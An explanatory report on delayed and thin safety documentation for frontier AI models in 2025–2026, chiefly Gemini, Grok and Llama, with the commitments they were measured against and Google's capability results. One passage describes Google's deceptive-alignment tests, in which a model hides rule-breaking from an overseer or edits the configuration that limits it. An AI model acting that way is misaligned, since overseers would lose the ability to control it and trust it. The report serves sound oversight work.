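# Thin safety reports for frontier AI models in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok

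## Model cards and what the companies had promised to publish

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes how it made a model, what the model does well and badly, and what safety tests it ran. The card matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at release. For these it is often the only public account of whether the developer checked for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In 2025 Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI each released a leading model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4). Critics complained that the safety documents came late, contained almost nothing on these dangers, or did not exist. Much of the criticism rested on voluntary promises the companies had made in 2023 and 2024.

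### From two pages to system cards

Model cards predate the worry about AI and weapons. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them for a conference held in January 2019, and eight of its nine authors gave Google addresses. The paper was written with narrow, single-purpose programs in mind, and its two worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. Researchers had recently shown that commercial computer-vision systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, and such faults had been discovered only after the systems were in use.

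The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues was a record of one or two pages with nine headings, including basic details, intended use, training data and caveats. Its central part was test results broken down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one group. They also allowed developers some secrecy, writing that the section on model details was not a "requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques".

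General-purpose models fit this template badly. A smile detector has one task and a handful of error rates, whereas a chatbot can write software, discuss chemistry and operate other programs. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original guidance has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and does not tie each score to the benchmark (the standard set of test questions) and the prompts that produced it.

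Frontier developers kept the model card but changed its contents. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs "system cards", some of which are more than a hundred pages long, while Google and Meta generally use "model card". Both terms refer to the same kind of document, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model.

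### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Newer model cards add dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Developers cannot test this directly, because that would mean letting a malicious amateur try to make a pathogen with the model's help. They instead use exam questions, simulated computer networks to break into, and planning tasks for laboratory work. The raw results are hard to interpret without something to compare them with.

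Take the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory methods and on fixing experiments that involve human pathogens. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the models tested scored between 48.3% and 61%. On their own those look like middling exam marks. The baseline, the score of human experts or earlier models against which one reads a result, changes the picture. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that 31% is already above the median score of expert biologists, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their own specialities. So the weakest of the models did considerably better than a typical expert. (The comparison is a loose one, because each expert answered only a subset of the questions and the models faced the whole set.)

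Developers turn such comparisons into decisions by setting thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a given level. Suppose a hypothetical framework calls for extra safeguards once a model could give someone with basic training substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer treats any score above 31% on this test as a warning sign. A score of 48.3% would trigger the warning, but it would not prove that the model had reached the threshold, because a model that knows why an experiment failed may still be unable to guide a beginner through the whole process. The Beam report has a similar caveat that a related virology test measures relevant knowledge and not "end-to-end biological misuse capability". After the warning, the developer would run harder tests and conclude that the model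 has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or might have. If the developer publishes only that conclusion, readers cannot check the steps that led to it.

### What each company signed

The first promise dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but does not list xAI as a signatory.

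The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns publication. Companies undertook to publish a report for every significant new public release within the scope of the text. Each report should cover:

- the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities;
- limitations in performance that bear on where the model is fit for use;
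- effects on societal risks such as bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before release.

Another commitment lists what testers should look at: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias and discrimination.

The companies promised to publish results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The July text also applies only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company could argue that a model that only matched its rivals needed no report. Wang and colleagues found that when the second group signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. Google and Meta had signed under the narrower July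 wording. This may not matter much for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google advertised it as ahead on common benchmarks, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it would "almost certainly" fall within the scope.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues criticise this lack of monitoring, as well as the commitments' vague wording. To score the companies, they had to split the promise on public reporting into seven yes-or-no items, and they concede that this method can lose valuable information. The commitments outlasted the Biden administration, which had secured them, and were not undone when President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded. By their terms, they last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

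In October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies followed with its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under the code, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all significant new releases of advanced systems, including details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The list of risks to test for resembles the White House one, with nuclear weapons added. The code goes further by covering advanced systems in general, whether or not they are more powerful than everything on the market, and by making no exception for dangerous capabilities in its clause on public reports. But the code is guidance, and it has no list of signatories, only a remark that organisations "may endorse" it.

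That makes it harder to establish who is bound by it. Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also named Google as one of thirteen companies that had pledged to report on their practices under the code (OECD, 2025), and its *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Google among the first to file. Meta belonged to the task force that informed the design of the reporting scheme, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. But neither Meta nor xAI appears in the first round or in the OECD's register of later reports, which runs to November 2026. A filing would not replace a model card, because companies describe their general practices for managing risk and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

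All three companies signed the third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain and South Korea announced it with sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Some press reports wrongly date the summit to February 2024. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The Seoul text is especially important in xAI's case. The company had agreed to it but not to the White House pledges, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

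The White House text asks for a report on each model, whereas the main product of the Seoul summit was to be a safety framework from each company, due before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), require signatories to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to assess whether a model has breached them or is close to doing so. Signatories are not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, including Google DeepMind (Google's AI division), Meta and xAI.

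The Seoul commitments are less strict about individual models than their reputation suggests. Signatories affirm that they will publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and promise "public transparency" about how they assess risks and apply their thresholds. No clause clearly requires a separate document for every release or the results of each dangerous-capability test. The commitments do cover more models than the July 2023 text, because they define "frontier AI" to include models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them.

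An exception lets signatories withhold details if publishing them would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets, and if that harm would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both grounds are reasonable in principle. A list of the pathogen questions that a model answers correctly could help an attacker, and a full description of a test setup might help a competitor. But each company decides for itself whether the exception applies, and outsiders cannot check that decision without seeing the withheld information. The company also doesn't have to disclose that it is using the exception, so a gap in a model card might mean that the company found something dangerous, is protecting a trade secret or never ran the test.

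Signatories should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, but the public cannot see whether they do. They should also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models. A company could satisfy that clause by writing that no outsider was involved, but leaving out the explanation altogether is harder to defend. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, from the campaign group PauseAI, bases its main accusation on such an omission.

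None of the three texts requires a report within a set number of days of release. They also don't define a "significant" release or the minimum information a report should include about a test.

### Five questions to put to a safety report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), one attempt to define that minimum, proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Five simpler questions are enough to compare the documents from Google, Meta and xAI, whatever their length.

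1. Which dangerous capabilities did the developer test? Good news about cyberattacks tells a reader nothing about biological weapons. The lists in the White House and G7 texts give a rough idea of what ought to be there, and a named risk with no test beside it is at least a gap that outsiders can ask about.

2. What numbers and baselines does the document give? The pathogen test above shows how much depends on the second half of the question, since 48.3% looks poor until one knows how the experts did. Even a precise figure can be nearly useless. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own reporting template for OLMo 2, a small open model, they entered a safety score of 80.6 and had to put "N.A." under the metric.

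3. What threshold did the developer apply, and with what verdict? Without a threshold, no score, however high, commits the developer to anything. With a verdict and no score, an outsider cannot dispute the judgement or see how much room was left before the next model.

4. Under what conditions did the test run? Three details matter here. One is the checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the developer tested, which may be less capable than the version it released. Another is whether the safeguards were on. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero, but that zero reflects the refusals, and it can vanish once a user finds a way around them. (With open weights, where anyone can download the model's parameters, users can also train the refusals away.) The last is elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through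 tools, careful prompts and repeated attempts. Dhar and colleagues note that scores can vary significantly with the prompts alone, so a half-hearted test can make a capable model look safe.

5. Which external testers took part? A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the answer. Outside testers include specialist firms and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body to which Google had given earlier Gemini models, as Nolan and Kahn report. The name matters because readers can then judge the tester's competence and independence, and ask what it found. Dhar and colleagues want reports to name the evaluator and to link to its assessment of the version it tested. A phrase such as "external experts" gives a reader nobody to ask.

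## When each model was released and when its report appeared

Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025), and people could use it the same day. Google published the first model card 22 days later, on 16 April, and a longer one on 28 April, according to TIME. xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4 and seems never to have published one for Grok 3. Meta published its report on Llama 4 promptly. Critics also cited two OpenAI releases alongside Google's, and OpenAI defended one of them with an argument that any developer could use.

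| Model | Public release | First safety document | Gap | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | System card | 22 days | None for the delay; OpenAI said its testing was "rigorous" |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | None that reviewers could find by July | No card | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, fuller card on 28 April | 22 days; 34 days to the fuller card | An "experimental" release, later a "preview"; full report once per model family |
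| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Model card, public by 9 April | 4 days at most | Not needed |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | No report | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card with the date 20 August | 42 days | None |

The gaps run from the day the public could first use each model, whatever the developer called the release.

During the three-week delay, nobody outside Google could look up whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help malicious people build biological weapons. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, raised this concern a few days after the release. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to give such help, and Google was now offering a model that was supposedly better than theirs. Google's card of 28 April, published 34 days after the model's release, reported "significant" but not yet dangerous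 improvements in areas including hacking, as TIME summarised it.

OpenAI had done much the same in February with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, though it gave Transformer's author some information about its safety testing on request. Transformer judged the Gemini case worse, calling it the most significant release without any safety information that its author could think of.

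### When the Grok 4 card became public

Musk unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July, and it was available to users immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said that it had no model card. Nolan asked xAI whether a card existed or would follow, but the company did not reply. She reported on 17 July that earlier Grok models had no published safety tests either.

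Sources conflict on when xAI released a safety report for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, but TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had not released any safety report for the model. The card's date alone doesn't settle this, because it is marked "Last updated" and a company can publish a document after the date printed on it.

The original version of Grok 4's model card must have been public by 22 August at the latest, a week before TIME's article. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reported that xAI had removed a passage about the UK AI Security Institute from the card on 21 or 22 August, and reproduced the missing text. In late August, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #131 Part 2* also noted that Grok 4 "finally has a model card". TIME was wrong on this point, perhaps because its reporter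 had last checked before the card came out.

The best estimate for the Grok 4 card's publication date is 20 August, though the exact day is uncertain. xAI (2025) put that date on its safety framework, which AI Lab Watch says appeared together with the card. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also links to the Grok 4 card under a file name that begins with that date. If the card went up on 22 August, the gap between the model's release and the card was 44 days instead of 42.

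The edit also shows that such dates can be unreliable. xAI changed the text without announcing it and left "Last updated: August 20" in place, so two different versions of the card have the same date.

xAI's card also describes Grok 4 as it stood in August. By then xAI had added instructions and filters meant to block harmful requests, whereas AI Lab Watch says the model had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July. The card's refusal rates are therefore little evidence of how the July version handled such requests. The results on dangerous capabilities may apply better to that version, since xAI removed the safeguards for those tests.

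The framework was also late. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months, but it took about six. xAI meant the draft for "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok 3.

xAI's record on publishing model cards changed from August 2025. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, the Grok 4.1 card 17 November, and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) 7 April 2026. xAI now states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. As far as the record shows, it has never publicly explained why the Grok 4 card was delayed.

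### "Experimental" and "preview"

Google's explanations for the delay changed over the spring. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", as TIME later recounted. She said Google put out such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model, and would publish a model card with the results of its earlier tests at the production launch.

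There is a decent case for this. Developers learn things from real users that they miss in the lab, and a small trial exposes fewer people to any remaining faults. The trial version may also be replaced within a few weeks, and a long report on it could mislead people who use the new version if they assume the results still apply. If every trial required a full report, developers might also run fewer trials.

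But that case depends on the trial being limited. From the first day, Google offered the model in Google AI Studio, its site for developers, and to subscribers of its paid Gemini Advanced service. Kavukcuoglu called it "experimental" and also Google's "most advanced model for complex tasks". Then, days before Doshi's interview, Google opened it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME, saying it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people "asap". Those users had the model for about two weeks before the first card appeared. Google may well have kept treating the release as an experiment internally, but that label did not change the access of a person asking the model about pathogens or malware.

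Doshi said Google had already run the tests, which also weakens her reason for the delay. If so, the company could have published a short summary of the results with a note that the model might change. It did something close to this on 16 April, while still calling the model a "preview", so the label can't have prevented publication.

By then Google had a second defence. Its spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed technical report would come when the final version of the model family was fully available. Google planned to publish such a report "once per model family". The White House commitments set no deadline, so Google could choose the schedule that suited it. The card of 16 April was early if the schedule started at full availability, but three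 weeks late if it started with public access.

One report per family makes some sense on technical grounds. Models in a family share much of their design and training, and repeating every test for each minor variant may take effort that could go into better tests of the strongest one. But Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which are models that a developer trains further for a particular use such as coding or cybersecurity. These can behave very differently from the original model. For example, a family report might show that the base model was poor at hacking, but readers would still know little about a version trained to find security flaws.

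### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because of the model's capabilities rather than its stage of release. Kahn and Nolan report that the company considered it "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering), such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April and did publish a safety report for them.

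This argument is stronger than Google's. If o3 outperforms GPT-4.1 at every task relevant to building a weapon, and OpenAI's tests place o3 below the threshold for extra safeguards, then GPT-4.1 is below it too, and testing it separately would add little. The White House and Seoul texts follow a similar logic in leaving out models that trail the frontier. Requiring a developer to write a hundred pages on each weaker model would probably produce poor reports.

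But OpenAI ranked its models on "many" general benchmarks, not all of them. A model that leads in mathematics or programming probably, but not certainly, leads in virology too. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a release. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that level.

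A system card also covers more than capability. A weaker model that readily answers dangerous questions can do more harm than a stronger one that refuses them, and a report on o3 can't show how often GPT-4.1 refuses. OpenAI could have answered most of these objections with a page or two comparing GPT-4.1's results on a few tests with those of GPT-4o and o3.

### Late reports and missing tests

An outsider can use these dates to tell whether the public had safety information when each model became available. It did not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Research, GPT-4.1 or either Grok model. It is much harder to tell whether the developer had run the safety tests by then.

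Bankston saw two possible explanations for Google's late and sparse first card. Google might not have finished testing before the release, and might still have been testing in mid-April. Or it might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. Google's own account is closer to the second explanation. The dates fit both, because a company could publish results in April whether it tested in February or only started testing in April.

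In August, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute for an outside check only after the model's public release on 25 March.

With Grok 4 the evidence for early testing is one adviser's word. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied in July that the company had done no safety testing. According to Nolan, he said that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests these were and "whether they were done properly". The August card does contain results of this kind, which makes Hendrycks's claim more believable. But xAI gives no dates for the tests, so it may have run some of them after the launch. (In the Grok 4 Fast card a month later, xAI did specify that it had evaluated the model before release.)

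Publishing a report on time doesn't prove that the testing was good. Meta published a model card within days of releasing Llama 4, but Kahn and Nolan found it similar in length and detail to the six-page card that Google took three weeks to publish.

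## Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successors

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained no results on dangerous capabilities. A longer version twelve days later had results in four areas, including a warning about cyberattacks. Google's later documents describe its testing in much more detail, although the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 contained less than the report on the previous model. For most tests, Google has never published the score that would put a model over a threshold.

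### The card of 16 April 2025

The 16 April version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is mostly about ordinary performance. One page compares the model's scores in mathematics, coding and science with those of rival models. Another explains how Google obtained the scores, including the settings and whether it counted one attempt or several. On safety, the card lists the types of test Google carried out. One bullet point is "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations", which are tests for the dangerous capabilities in Google's published policy, but the card gives no results from them.

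So the card answers none of the five questions for dangerous capabilities. Google does not name the capabilities it tested or give any score, threshold or verdict. It leaves out the test conditions, though it described them carefully for the coding benchmarks. It also mentions no external testers. The card refers to evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team", but these seem to be Google's own staff from other teams.

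The only safety figures are changes in how often the model breaks Google's rules on harmful content, compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. Violations fell by 3.6 percentage points on text, 2.1 points across languages and 4.2 points on prompts with images.

These figures are hard to use without the starting rate. A fall of 3.6 percentage points from the older model to the newer one could mean that violations dropped from 4.0% of tests to 0.4%, or from 40.0% to 36.4%. Google would have eliminated nine in ten violations in the first case, but fewer than one in ten in the second. Google does mention "low violation rates", which points towards the first case, but it was describing a separate set of tests and gave no number for those either.

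The figures also depended heavily on the test. In May, Google published new ones for the same March version of the model, still measured against Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. The fall in text violations was now 7.0 points instead of 3.6, and the fall for images was 0.8 points instead of 4.2, so four fifths of the reported gain on images disappeared without any change to the model. Google said it had improved its tests, which is a fair reason to revise the figures, and warned readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier cards.

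Google said the main safety limitations were over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) and a tone that could still come across as "preachy". Both annoy users, but they have little to do with whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

### What critics said was missing

Kevin Bankston, a think-tank adviser, called the documentation "meager". He had earlier suspected that the tests were unfinished or that a new policy was to withhold the results. According to Kahn and Nolan, he especially wanted to see results from red-teaming, such as attempts to make the model give instructions for a bioweapon. He saw the card as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" among companies rushing their models to market.

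Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told TechCrunch that the card was so sparse that outsiders could not verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch he was glad that Google had published something but doubted that it would release fuller results promptly. He noted that Google had last released dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported the experts' shared complaint that missing safety details made the model's risks difficult to assess.

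Wildeford's objection is the hardest to answer because Google had promised to test for certain dangers and report on the tests, but the April card shows only that it ran tests of some kind. Woodside's worry was too pessimistic in this case, since the results came out within two weeks. When Google called talk of broken commitments "inaccurate", it did not explain why the card omitted the results.

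TechCrunch reported that the April card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, but a copy stored on 19 April does, in the bullet point quoted above, with a link to the policy. Either TechCrunch overlooked the line or Google added it in the first three days after publication. No earlier copy has come to light, and the printed date would be the same in both cases. The discrepancy makes little difference to the criticism, because the line contains no result.

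In the same card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By May, Google had removed that promise from the card's introduction and included the results in the card.

### The results of late April

The fuller card came out on 28 April. An updated version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, has results for the March model and a revised model Google released in May. The scores below are for the March model unless stated otherwise.

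Google's framework sets two thresholds for each danger. The higher one is the critical capability level, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The lower one is the alert threshold, which Google sets well below the critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level, so it does not have to repeat every test on every model. This approach depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly from one round to the next.

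Google reported on four areas.

A model reaches the critical level for CBRN weapons if it can significantly help a person with few resources follow scientific procedures, enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with scored multiple-choice questions and had specialists judge its answers to open questions about separate steps of making a weapon. The answers were accurate, detailed and somewhat more useful than a web search. But the model did not consistently get a user through the hardest stages, so Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Google did not ask any open questions about chemical weapons itself. It left chemistry to external testers and did not include their results in this part of the card.

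The cyber tests were mostly "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated computer system and find hidden information. Challenges were rated easy, medium or hard, with "hard" meaning the level of an experienced security professional. In a set that tests whether a model can attack on its own, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. In a broader set covering the skills attackers need, it solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

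Google used RE-Bench to look for signs that the model could speed up AI development. The benchmark is a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that take a skilled person several hours. The model averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 matches a careful human solution.

The last area was deceptive alignment, the risk that a model might pursue its own aims while hiding this from the people in charge of it. Google tested two abilities such a model would need: stealth, such as breaking a company's rules in a customer-support job without the overseer noticing, and situational awareness, such as realising that it can edit the configuration file that limits it. The model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

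Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level, but had reached the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model at Level 1 would cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google expected that models might reach that level "in the foreseeable future", and said it would test more often and bring forward its safeguards. The crossing of the alert threshold was the most important safety finding about the model, and the April card did not mention it.

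The summary table lists scores and verdicts but gives no figure for the alert threshold or the critical level. A reader can tell that the cyber scores were high enough to trigger the alert and too low for the critical level, but not how close they came to the critical level.

Bankston proposed two explanations for the empty April card. A third possibility is that Google released the model before finishing its tests. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, so by the logic of its framework it could have released the new model before testing was complete. However, Google wrote in the April card that it had held its evaluations "prior to release", and it included the framework tests among them. In the May version, Google dropped "prior to release" from that sentence and moved the framework tests to a separate section.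 This may be ordinary editing, but it removed a plain statement about timing when outsiders were asking about it.

In the May update, Google repeated only part of the cyber tests on the new version and relied on the March results for the other three areas. Cyber was the sensible area to retest because the new version was noticeably better at writing code. The scores hardly changed (5 of 8 easy, 13 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard), and Google again judged that the model was below the critical level.

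The technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family followed in mid-2025. It again reported significant gains in some capabilities and no critical level reached in any of the four areas. It mainly added information about methods. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) described Google's chemical and biological reporting as having a "moderate level of detail", with other models and some human results as baselines. It rated the level of detail for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, which had more than ten such evaluations, as "high". A November edition credited Google with describing the test environment, tools and baselines of its cyber tests. It cited pages 27 to 35, which must be from the technical report because the model card was much shorter.

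### More scores, then fewer

Google published four more sets of results between August 2025 and October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that tries several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than earlier cards, and Google covered dangerous capabilities in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google then went back to a single short card with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). For Gemini 4 Argon, it again published a card and a separate report.

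The table compares the documents that preceded Argon's. The figures for 2.5 Pro are those of the March version.

| Test or verdict | 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cyber challenges | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 | No score |
| Simulated full cyberattacks | No score | No score | 0 of 13 | No score |
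| RE-Bench (1 = human solution) | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | No total; almost 100% success on three challenges |
| CBRN alert threshold | Not reached | Reached; critical level not ruled out | Not reached, under a revised framework | Not reached |
| Cyber alert threshold | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |

Google widened the range of dangers it tested for over this period. The Gemini 3 Pro report added harmful manipulation, which Google tested in an experiment on 610 people. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with the usual arguments. Google then measured whether their opinions had changed, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro,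 and did not come near the alert threshold.

The reports' numerical detail did not grow in the same way. The Gemini 3 Pro report explains a cyber result better than any of the other documents. Google had expected its hard challenges to become too easy soon, so it commissioned thirteen new ones, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve old challenges and none of the new ones. These results show why Google placed the model above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

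Three months later, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro showed "an increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro and had not reached the critical level, but gave no score. It referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. Cyber was the only area where every Gemini model in the table had been above the alert threshold, so a score would have been most useful there. Without one, readers cannot tell whether 3.1 Pro had started to solve the full attacks or had only solved one more of the older challenges, the twelfth.

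The same card is more informative on AI research. It gives both models' RE-Bench scores and an example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed the average score of 1.27 below the alert threshold. This suggests that the threshold is well above the human reference solution, but Google didn't state it. A threshold that high could be justified, because RE-Bench tasks are short and self-contained while most AI research is not. Readers could judge this better if they knew the number.

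Google's reporting on content safety is about as detailed as it was in April 2025. It still gives changes in violation rates rather than the rates themselves, and readers can't add the changes up because Google uses a different comparison model each time and revises the tests between cards. In the Deep Think card, Google reports that text violations fell by 16.3 percentage points compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means Gemini 2.5 Pro must have broken the rules in at least 16.3% of those tests. The prompts may well have been unusually provocative, and the figure doesn't measure everyday use. Still, it would be hard to guess a rate that high from the "low violation rates" Google had reported for that model in the spring.

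Argon's documents brought the largest increase in length. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in the card and 217 in the separate report, which is thirty times the length of the April 2025 card. He welcomed the added length but was less happy with the contents. He often came across scores and had "no way to tell what they meant", and he felt that the report concentrated on the wrong details. He also accused Google of picking comparisons that Argon would always win, setting it against Gemini 3.8 Flash on one measure and Gemini 3.1 Pro on another. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

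### Thresholds that moved

Deep Think was the first Gemini model to raise a serious question about biological and other CBRN weapons. In August 2025, Google DeepMind judged that the model's knowledge of some weapon scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold, and could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. In May, Google had written that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach any critical level outside cyber. Its framework allows for this by calling for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability, and Google ran them. But the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is supposed to give Google time to prepare safeguards, and Google could not be sure that Deep Think was still within that gap.

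The judgement rested mainly on fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They found "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of the process. Google published neither their estimates nor the scenarios. The scenarios could plainly help an attacker, but an average estimate of the uplift seems less likely to.

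Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards, including filters on dangerous answers, monitoring of use and the power to disable accounts. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards were sufficient). The model card links a test to a conclusion and then to a decision, which is roughly how a threshold should work. No earlier Gemini card had done this for CBRN.

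In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level, but it did not publish that analysis. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, was below even the alert threshold.

Google had revised its framework in between. The old critical level concerned a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios, and includes attackers with moderate resources as well as those with few. Google says the new version is better calibrated to real-world harm.

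The change has some merit, since a threshold based on knowledge alone could be reached too early. Google also drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work either with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Such a trial resembles the actual danger much more closely than an exam does.

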